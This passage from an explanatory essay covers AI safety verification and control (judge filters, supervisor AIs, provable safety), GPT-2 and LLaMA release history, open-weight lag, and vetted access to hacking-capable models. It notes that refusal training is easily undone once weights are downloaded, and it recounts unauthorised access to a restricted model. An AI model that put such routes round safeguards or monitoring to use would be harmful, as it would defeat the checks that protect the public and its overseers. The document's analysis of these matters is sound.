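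Pérez-Acle also considers secrecy, the concern of Lampson's confinement problem. His rule is that a program must publish the same output whichever of two secrets it receives. Under this rule, finite evidence can't reveal every leak or confirm every program that doesn't leak. If one run has published a number and the other has published nothing, the second may just be slow. An act like opening the safe is easier to detect, because anyone who watches for long enough will see it happen.

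### Verifying systems that learn

A better defence of the paper's pessimism is that developers can't easily follow CSER's advice to write code that is easy to verify, because they don't write a large neural network line by line. Training sets the network's weights, and developers often can't explain what those weights do. Alfonseca and colleagues note that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets a specification, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as train scheduling. People would want a superintelligence to work on epidemics and climate change, with the state of the world as its input. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that people can assume an unverified superintelligence would run without disaster, as billions of unverified programs on phones already do.

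Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the theorem but propose building AI systems from parts already proved safe. An ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation, so in principle a checker could try every input, but even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10^236 possible versions, too many to test. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter, a separate "judge" program that examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default, so nobody has to predict what the network will do.

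The filter is only as good as the judge, which needs a precise definition of harm. Agents also run a model repeatedly, and the judge's approval of single outputs doesn't cover a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues would force every agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. They acknowledge that this lets safety be checked but doesn't guarantee it, and the check might still take too long.

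Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that the difficulty remains even when machines are finite. He concedes that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system, though this may take hopelessly long. But he argues that no algorithm can establish safety across all possible finite hardware configurations, or decide in every case whether a system that rewrites itself will remain safe after the next change. A second AI as supervisor doesn't help, he argues, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI that needed auditing.

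He concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behavior has stopped changing. This seems too strong, because a system could keep changing forever while every output passed through a fixed filter that it could not alter, and people could then prove that no output would ever break the filter's rule. As with the original theorem, the impossibility applies to a method that must work for every system. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) also finds a conflict between being safe, being trusted and matching human ability, but only under strict definitions of all three. It acknowledges that looser definitions that are still useful in practice might avoid the conflict.

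The most ambitious response is to have AI do the verification. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that people would not need to find or even understand the proofs, only to understand the specification and the proof-checking program, which can be a few hundred lines long. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that AI systems asked to write code and prove it correct succeeded 82% of the time in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. This approach partly answers the objection that a program written by a confined oracle is too long for anyone to check. People would run the verified program and keep the network that wrote it confined.

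However, the proof covers only what somebody has specified. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* points out that a proof of safety relies on a model of the world, and someone still has to show that the model is accurate enough. This is easier to show for a messaging app than for advice on an epidemic.

### Yampolskiy's claim that advanced AI is uncontrollable

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, makes a much broader claim than the harm theorem. He asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", and concludes that it can't fully do so. He agrees that people can verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. But he judges the problem by its hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he expects developers to reach that case eventually. He thinks the most they can achieve is "safer AI".

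Part of Yampolskiy's argument is that the burden of proof lies with developers, since computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they spend heavily on it, and he knows of no proof that this one is. That is a reasonable complaint about developers who assume a solution will turn up, but the lack of a proof that something is possible doesn't make it impossible. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone could ever think of, which a single counterexample would refute. Yudkowsky also distinguished a mathematical proof of impossibility from being unable to see a way, and said he had only ever meant the latter.

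Yampolskiy writes that where extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". This is hard to accept, because a one in a million chance of catastrophe is far better than one in ten, though neither is zero. It is also hard to reconcile with his own hope for safer AI. Alfonseca and colleagues likewise describe their theorem as a limit on using one AI to guarantee that another poses no catastrophic risk at all. A developer deciding whether to release a system needs to know how large the risk is, which computability theory can't measure.

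## GPT-2, LLaMA and the release of model weights

In February 2019 the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI had to judge a risk of this kind with very little evidence. It had trained a language model called GPT-2 on eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text, and the model could continue an opening line for several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the training code, the data and the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights).

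OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam. All of these are misuse by people, not the model acting on its own goals. OpenAI admitted that it was not sure withholding the full model was right and called the decision an experiment. It knew that other researchers could build an equivalent model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what such systems would mean.

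### Nine months of staged release

Over the following months OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, which means publishing one model in a family and studying its effects before publishing the next, usually stronger one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) described the process. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions.

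| Release date (2019) | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Text from the largest GPT-2 model was only slightly more credible than text from the next largest, which made OpenAI more inclined to release the model. Less reassuringly, terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

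OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. Suppose a model wrote 10,000 of a million posts on a website, and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the posts people wrote. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six of its alarms would be false. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 99.9%, about one alarm in eleven would be false.

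Meanwhile, Solaiman and colleagues watched public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was writing code to do it, and the people talking seemed to understand little of the technology. They attributed the talk, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of OpenAI's announcement, so the warning may have caused some of the interest. They acknowledged that such monitoring is poor at detecting state agencies and sophisticated criminals, who had the most resources to misuse the model. OpenAI's conclusion that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" therefore applies mainly to amateurs.

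By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a similar model more than five times as large. A student in Munich planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published one, partly to show that it was feasible. By the time OpenAI released the full model on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019), others had released larger language models. OpenAI had kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

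The method gives early warning only if people misuse a small model in roughly the way they would misuse a large one. That was a fair assumption for spam, but it would be wrong for a danger that begins abruptly at some level of ability, as in Yudkowsky's argument.

### The argument over GPT-2

Most academic researchers in the field reacted badly. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention. The digital-rights group EFF took no position on whether to withhold the model, but objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without properly supporting its warnings.

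Hugh Zhang made a more developed case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. Society has to restrict access to viruses because knowing about them does not protect anyone, but a deceptive technology loses most of its power once the public knows what it can do. Stalin's censors could erase people from photographs because few viewers knew this was possible, whereas Photoshop has done little damage because everybody has heard of it. Zhang therefore thought that publishing GPT-2 would protect people better than hiding it. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, objected that fakes were easier to make than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth.

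Zhang's view held up better, at least for GPT-2. In 2024 Jack Clark, who was one of the people behind the original announcement and by then worked at Anthropic, looked back on it. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him as saying that people who understand a technology can often foresee its effects, but have a poor record of predicting when they will come and how severe they will be. Willison noted that by 2024 anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20.

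Zhang's argument doesn't extend to every later model, and he did not claim that it would. He wrote that nobody should make sufficiently dangerous destructive technologies easily accessible. A model that can break into a hospital's computers is closer to this category, because knowing that such models exist does not make the computers secure.

### The LLaMA leak

OpenAI had shared its larger models with four research organisations before publishing them. Some signed a legal agreement and received the model, while others could only query it through a secure interface. In August 2019, six months after the announcement, nobody had yet published a full-size model.

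In February 2023, Meta, the parent company of Facebook, invited researchers to apply for the weights of LLaMA, a set of language models it had trained. About a week after Meta began taking requests, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link from which anyone could download the weights, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful language model yet to reach the public. Within a day, somebody reported running the smallest version in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single high-end gaming card could provide.

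The barrier that failed was Meta's screening of recipients. People noticed almost immediately, but this did little good because the files were already spreading.

A company that gives the wrong person access to a hosted model can close that person's account, but if it sends them the weights, they can give copies to everyone else. To prevent a leak, Meta had to judge every applicant it approved correctly, and every computer holding the files had to stay secure for as long as the recipients kept them. Even a well-meaning recipient's careless colleague could cause a leak. The chance of a leak therefore rises with the number of recipients, just as the chance of catastrophe does in Yudkowsky's argument.

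After a leak, access terms mainly restrain the people least likely to cause trouble. *Runaway LLaMA* gives the example of Stanford University researchers who had built a version of LLaMA that follows instructions. They withheld its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, although strangers could already download the leaked original. The article nevertheless concludes that openness does more good than restricted release.

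Hosting a model first works only if the developer protects the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service and intended to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), written before either leak, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. This would make screening fairer and probably more informative. But the weights would be just as easy to copy, so the board would also have to limit most auditors to a hosted version.

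### Why safeguards do not survive a download

The programs that check requests and answers on a hosted model are not part of its weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those programs. The other common safeguard, training the model to refuse harmful requests, is built into the weights. But anyone who has the weights can change any of them, and further training can undo the refusal training.

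The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly tests what models can do for a hacker. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, calls refusal training "often easily reversible" by anyone with the weights. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's tests of two leading Chinese models. Publication is irreversible not only because copies survive, but also because the developer cannot impose new safeguards on them. The developer therefore has to foresee each misuse before publishing.

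A more durable method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

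### The case for openness

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights, and AISI's researchers use open models for it. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims instead of trusting its reputation. Users get a model that no provider can alter or discontinue, often at a much lower price. One of AISI's long hacking tests cost about $85 to run on the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 on the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. This price competition is good for users, but it also lowers costs for attackers.

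Defenders can use open models as well. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems broke into its network in 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this claim overstated, pointing out that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

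Releasing weights also spreads power. If only three or four companies have the strongest models, those companies, or a government that controls them, will decide what everyone else may use the models for. Yudkowsky's plan for strict secrecy has this drawback in an extreme form. Advocates of closed models have to explain who would supervise the people holding them.

### The marginal-risk test

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of existing technology. They argued that it proves little to show only that an open model can help with some crime, as critics often do, because a search engine might help just as much. An analyst would name a specific threat, establish how serious it is without open models and how well current defences cope, and then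 look for evidence of what open models add. The analyst would also ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state any assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to earlier studies and found that most had left out some of its steps. They concluded that the available research was not enough to establish the marginal risk of open models in many areas. They thought the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws was low at the time, but found a stronger case for concern about fake intimate images.

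The answer for software may have changed since. *Open-weight models*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, reports an October 2026 experiment on security fixes for the Firefox browser. Developers often publish the code of a fix before users receive the update. The open model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Skilled people could already do this, so the marginal risk comes from the lower cost and the larger number of people who could now do it. The test also suggests that developers could reduce the risk by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

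One weakness of the test is that the baseline moves with each release. Each developer can compare its model with the last one published, find a small difference and release its own, but many small differences can add up to a large one. OpenAI reasoned partly in this way in 2019 when it compared the full GPT-2 with the version it had released in August. In 2026 Moonshot could point out that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on its hacking test, above Kimi's 81%, so that by that comparison Kimi added almost nothing.

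In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues (2023) accepted that open release had been beneficial for most software and most AI, but argued that the risks could outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models that developers might build fairly soon. They also thought developers could get many of the benefits in other ways, such as giving outside auditors privileged access or letting more people take part in decisions about a model.

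Much of the disagreement is about who should have to produce evidence. Kapoor and colleagues want it from people who would restrict a model, which is reasonable when the alternative is restricting useful things on a hunch. But the best evidence of harm would come after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model. It therefore seems better to ask the developer for evidence of safety before release if a model is well beyond anything already public. The marginal-risk test works for a model that merely matches what people can already download, because withholding such a model would protect almost nobody.

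### How far open models trailed in December 2026

Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own servers on 23 October 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that anyone could download it by 5 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, just below the 66.4% of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5. The French company Mistral also released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October, and Amazon released those of Ergo on 1 December.

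Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. Raschka (2026) did this on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, AISI repeated its hacking tests on new, better-defended simulated networks, and Kimi performed about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June.

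| Source | Date | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Ergo) |
| AISI | December 2026 | Hacking | 4–5 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

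AISI's figures are probably the best guide for decisions about dangerous models, because they measure a dangerous ability directly. AISI had estimated the gap for most of 2025 at 6 to 10 months, so it had narrowed by July, and it has stayed roughly the same since.

General scores may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found that open models lagged by 4–6 months on those with public questions and 8–10 months on those with secret ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The gap also depends on when it is measured. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that Kimi scored 55 at its launch on the firm Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58. Six weeks later, after more closed models had come out, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model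 Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the leaders.

### What withholding buys

With a lag of this size, a company that keeps a dangerous new model private or limits it to approved users, as Anthropic and Google did in 2026, can expect a comparable model to be available for download within about half a year. The value of that delay depends on how people use it.

Suppose that publishing a model is worth one unit of benefit a month, and that there is a 2% chance it would enable a harm costing 500 units. The expected harm is 10 units and a delay of six months costs 6. The delay is then worthwhile only if, supposing the danger is real, there is at least a 60% chance that people use the six months to avert the harm. If a rival is going to publish an equivalent model after three months, they have to finish in three. (The numbers are invented, and a larger possible harm would justify waiting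 for a much smaller chance of success.)

For hacking, the work is fairly well defined. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have similar ability without the safeguards. Defenders would have to find the flaws, write the fixes and get them onto people's machines, and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment suggests that this last step needs to be much faster. The equivalent task for GPT-2 was building a reliable detector of machine-written text, which nobody managed in the nine months available. The delay did lead to studies of misuse, a template legal agreement for sharing unreleased systems and some cooperation between laboratories, several of which held back their own large models.

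Moonshot published Kimi's weights less than two weeks after offering the model to customers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years, so although the release was staged, the gap was too short for that research.

A lead over rivals also affects the danger from misaligned systems, because it gives a developer room to slow down for safety. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom judged that openness would be mostly beneficial in the short term. In the longer term, he expected that sharing code and capabilities would make the race closer and leave the leading developer less of that room. He also thought openness might make a monopoly on advanced AI less likely, and he favoured sharing safety techniques in particular. A developer can share those without publishing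 the weights of its strongest model.

On nearly every measure, the open models of December 2026 are less than a year behind the leading models, and Yudkowsky wanted a responsible project to have a one-year lead. A delay of a few months can still help defenders fix a known list of software flaws, but alignment researchers have no such list, and nobody knows how many months they would need.

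## Vetted access to Claude Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Argon

In 2026 two companies tried to use such a delay to fix software flaws. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general AI system that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to organisations it had approved. On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and gave access first to approved cyber defenders.

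### Why Anthropic held Mythos Preview back

Before the announcement, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three examples. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. Developers had fixed the flaws in all three examples by the time of the announcement.

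Standard tests had become less informative. *Overview*, a summary of the model's system card (a developer's account of a model's tests and risks), reports that the model passed every exercise in the hacking test Cybench, so the test couldn't show the limits of the model's ability. The model scored 83% on CyberGym, which measures how well models find flaws. The best models had scored under 20% at the start of 2025, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

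Anthropic says in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, did not require the restriction. The company judged the risk of catastrophe low, and restricted access because attackers could have used the same skills as defenders. Another developer with the same rules could have sold the model to anyone.

### Who got access, and on what terms

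The restricted programme, Project Glasswing, began with 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic's rival Google. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could search for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and test their defences with simulated attacks. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which it would charge $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million received. Partners used the model through Anthropic or one of three cloud services, so they didn't need a copy of the weights.

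The system card limits partners to defensive work. Anthropic can't easily enforce this by reading their requests, because someone testing their own network asks for much the same help as someone breaking into another person's, so it has to rely heavily on knowing who its users are.

For the current version, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company also stores customers' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Security customers who had already arranged for Anthropic to store nothing can keep that arrangement until the company finishes a system that automatically checks data held by the customer. Until then, investigators who suspect one of these customers will have fewer records to examine.

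The clearest demonstration that a developer can withdraw a hosted model came when the US government issued an export-control order to suspend all access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and to a related model, Fable 5. Anthropic made Mythos 5 unavailable, and later restored it to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. Nobody could have withdrawn the model if its weights had been published. But because of the order, the defenders Anthropic had vetted also lost access.

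### Unapproved users on the first day

A small group of outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They got in through a contractor's computing environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

The access came to light about two weeks later. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the group had used the model continuously since the launch and still had access. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company was "investigating a report" of unauthorised access, which suggests it may have learned of the group from someone else rather than from its own monitoring. The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks, which is reassuring about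 the group but may also have made the intrusion harder to notice, since monitoring works best against people who make suspicious requests.

David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Each additional person with access adds to the risk, as each additional copy of a model does. Lindner also guessed that China must already have had access.

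The harm was still easier to limit than after the LLaMA leak, because Anthropic could cut off the outsiders' access. They were using the model on servers they didn't control, and nobody reported that they had obtained the weights.

### How Anthropic widened access

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. The new group included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

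The company was in a hurry because it expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, far more than the two hundred partners.

In May, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. It later developed such safeguards and released the Fable models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in dangerous areas.

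On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access (Todd, 2026, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). Security teams now apply for the level that suits their work, and biology researchers have a separate programme. Prices for Mythos have fallen to $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of what Anthropic planned to charge in April.

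Vetting therefore now determines who can use the model with fewer safeguards, rather than who can use it at all, as it did in April. This lets far more people benefit, but anyone who gets around Fable's safeguards has much of what Mythos offers without being vetted.

### Gemini 4 Argon and the Fairwind programme

Google set up its list of approved users before it announced Gemini 4 Argon. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced the Fairwind Program on 2 September as a way for governments and trusted partners to use Google's cyber-defence tools. Four weeks later, Google announced Argon as a model for programming, office work and cyber defence. As evidence of Argon's skill, the company said it had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide.

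Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the first defenders received Argon without its usual guardrails against hacking. Guardrails get in a defender's way because testing a hospital's network looks a lot like attacking it, which also makes requests a poor guide to intent. But without guardrails, Google depends more on choosing the right users and on noticing quickly if it has chosen badly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers both, with one section on monitoring and account enforcement after launch and another on trusted access through Fairwind.

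Google planned to let developers, businesses and consumers use Argon later. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that paying software developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan would be the first of these to get access, but that Google had confirmed no date for a general launch. These people qualify by paying, so from the start Fairwind offered defenders only a temporary lead. Anthropic, by contrast, said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

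Anthropic published its system card when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Google's post on Argon's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), appeared on 13 October, nearly two weeks after the model's announcement.

### What defenders found and fixed

By 22 May Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual. Mythos Preview also helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

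The partners reported these results themselves, through Anthropic, and outsiders can check few of them because companies often fix their products without announcing each flaw. The record for open-source software is much more detailed. Claude first lists possible flaws. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each one and writes a report for the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. Some maintainers ask for the unchecked findings instead.

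Openwall (2026) quoted the counts of reports and fixes shown on Anthropic's public dashboard in May. The November figures are from the same dashboard, where Anthropic (2026) counts flaws found by all its models, not only Mythos Preview.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
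| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still waiting for a fix tripled. The model was finding flaws faster than people could deal with them. In October, Anthropic said it had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. In May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A fix also protects only the people who install it, and the dashboard does not measure how many have.

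Anthropic responded on 8 October by launching a free service that lets maintainers request a scan of their project and check the findings themselves. This removes Anthropic's bottleneck but gives maintainers more work.

### The argument over 217 fixes

The harshest assessment came from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, who examined the ledger in which Anthropic lists the flaws it has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he found 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The remaining entries were 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn findings and 193 that Anthropic had not yet reported. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity adds that the number marked as fixed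 had risen by only 15 since early September.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis from a German website, objects that Garrity used the narrower of two counts. The broader count, from Anthropic's dashboard, is 629 fixes, including those that maintainers released without answering the report. The dashboard showed 421 fixes when Garrity wrote his September review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), so the broader count has since risen by 208, while the narrower one has risen by 15. His claim that fixes have stalled therefore looks wrong, but he is right that there are few of them, since even 629 is only about one in eight of the flaws reported.

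His criticism of the findings' quality is more convincing. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he made public, he rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

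Anthropic says that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, which is hard to reconcile with curl's experience. But that figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had checked, about a sixth of the total, and it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. Curl is one project and may not be typical, but a maintainer who has to reject most reports loses time that could have gone into fixes.

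Garrity also counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery was credited to Anthropic, and found that attackers had used only two of them. He takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. The evidence is weak, because the result would be the same if defenders had used their head start to fix the flaws before attackers found them. A better test would be how many of the 4,458 flaws with no known fix attackers go on to use.

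### Companies choose whom to protect

Anthropic and Google alone decided who would get these tools first. Most of Anthropic's named launch partners were large American companies that already had well-paid security teams. The security company SecurityPal (2026) argued in June that such firms were fixing their own code quickly, while volunteer-run projects were falling behind. It added that software is most exposed after a flaw is found and before it is fixed, and that Glasswing was creating thousands of these periods.

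Fixing widely used products protects the people who rely on them, including those who have never heard of Glasswing, which is a good reason to begin with operating systems and browsers. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and gave $4 million to organisations that support them. A long list of confirmed but unfixed flaws creates a new risk because it can leak, although a flaw that has existed for 27 years was already dangerous before anyone wrote it down. Anthropic publishes only a coded fingerprint of each flaw until its disclosure period ends.

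This doesn't answer the complaint about who chooses the partners. Selecting them by whether an attack could affect 100 million people favours large companies, and a small country's only water supplier might never qualify. The export-control episode showed that a government can also override the company's choices, and that foreign defenders may be the last to regain access. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work. That body could also settle disputes about the number of fixes, which the company now has to do with its own published figures.

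### Warnings as marketing

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier described the project as "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details but expected people to trust it.

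A company benefits when people believe its product is too powerful to sell, as critics of OpenAI said about GPT-2. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thinks the cases differ because OpenAI did not know what GPT-2 might do, while Anthropic could point to a specific danger. Developers had confirmed and fixed real flaws before the announcement. The fingerprints will let outsiders check later whether Anthropic had found what it said it had. Withholding the details until a fix exists is normal practice in the industry.

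Outside tests give some support to the claim that Mythos Preview was unusual. In AISI's tests, it was the first model to complete both simulated network attacks. Mozilla's results suggest that it was also better at finding flaws, though Firefox's developers may have searched harder the second time. Neither result rules out Schneier's view that other companies' models could have found many of the same flaws.

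Most of the people in this argument sell something. Altman runs a competitor, VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, and KIberblick runs a small AI flaw-finding project. A company could also exaggerate a real threat for marketing. The restriction cost Anthropic some sales, which is modest evidence that the company was sincere.

### How long the lead lasted

Restricting one model cannot keep its abilities from attackers for long if rivals soon have the same abilities. Anthropic gave this as its reason for acting quickly. Google announced Argon a little under six months after Mythos Preview. By then or soon after, Anthropic's less specialised models had caught up as well. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards removed, scored 67.6% on a hacking test called CyScenarioBench, while Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use, scored 61.7%.

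By 5 November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI later found in hacking tests that it was about level with Mythos 5, the improved successor to Mythos Preview. Defenders therefore had roughly seven months between Anthropic's announcement and the arrival of a comparable model that nobody could withdraw.

Three days before that, by Anthropic's more generous count, maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 open-source flaws reported to them. So for open-source software, the head start ended before most of the reported flaws were fixed. The large partners probably benefited much more, because they could fix their own code without waiting for volunteers, though only they know how much they have left to fix. The seven-month head start was still longer than it would have been if Anthropic had released the model publicly in April, and the 629 fixes are useful no matter who else can now search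 for flaws.

### The danger that vetting does not address

Both programmes screened for misuse by people, but that screening does not address the danger of a system acting on its own goals. Google assesses the two dangers in separate parts of its report.

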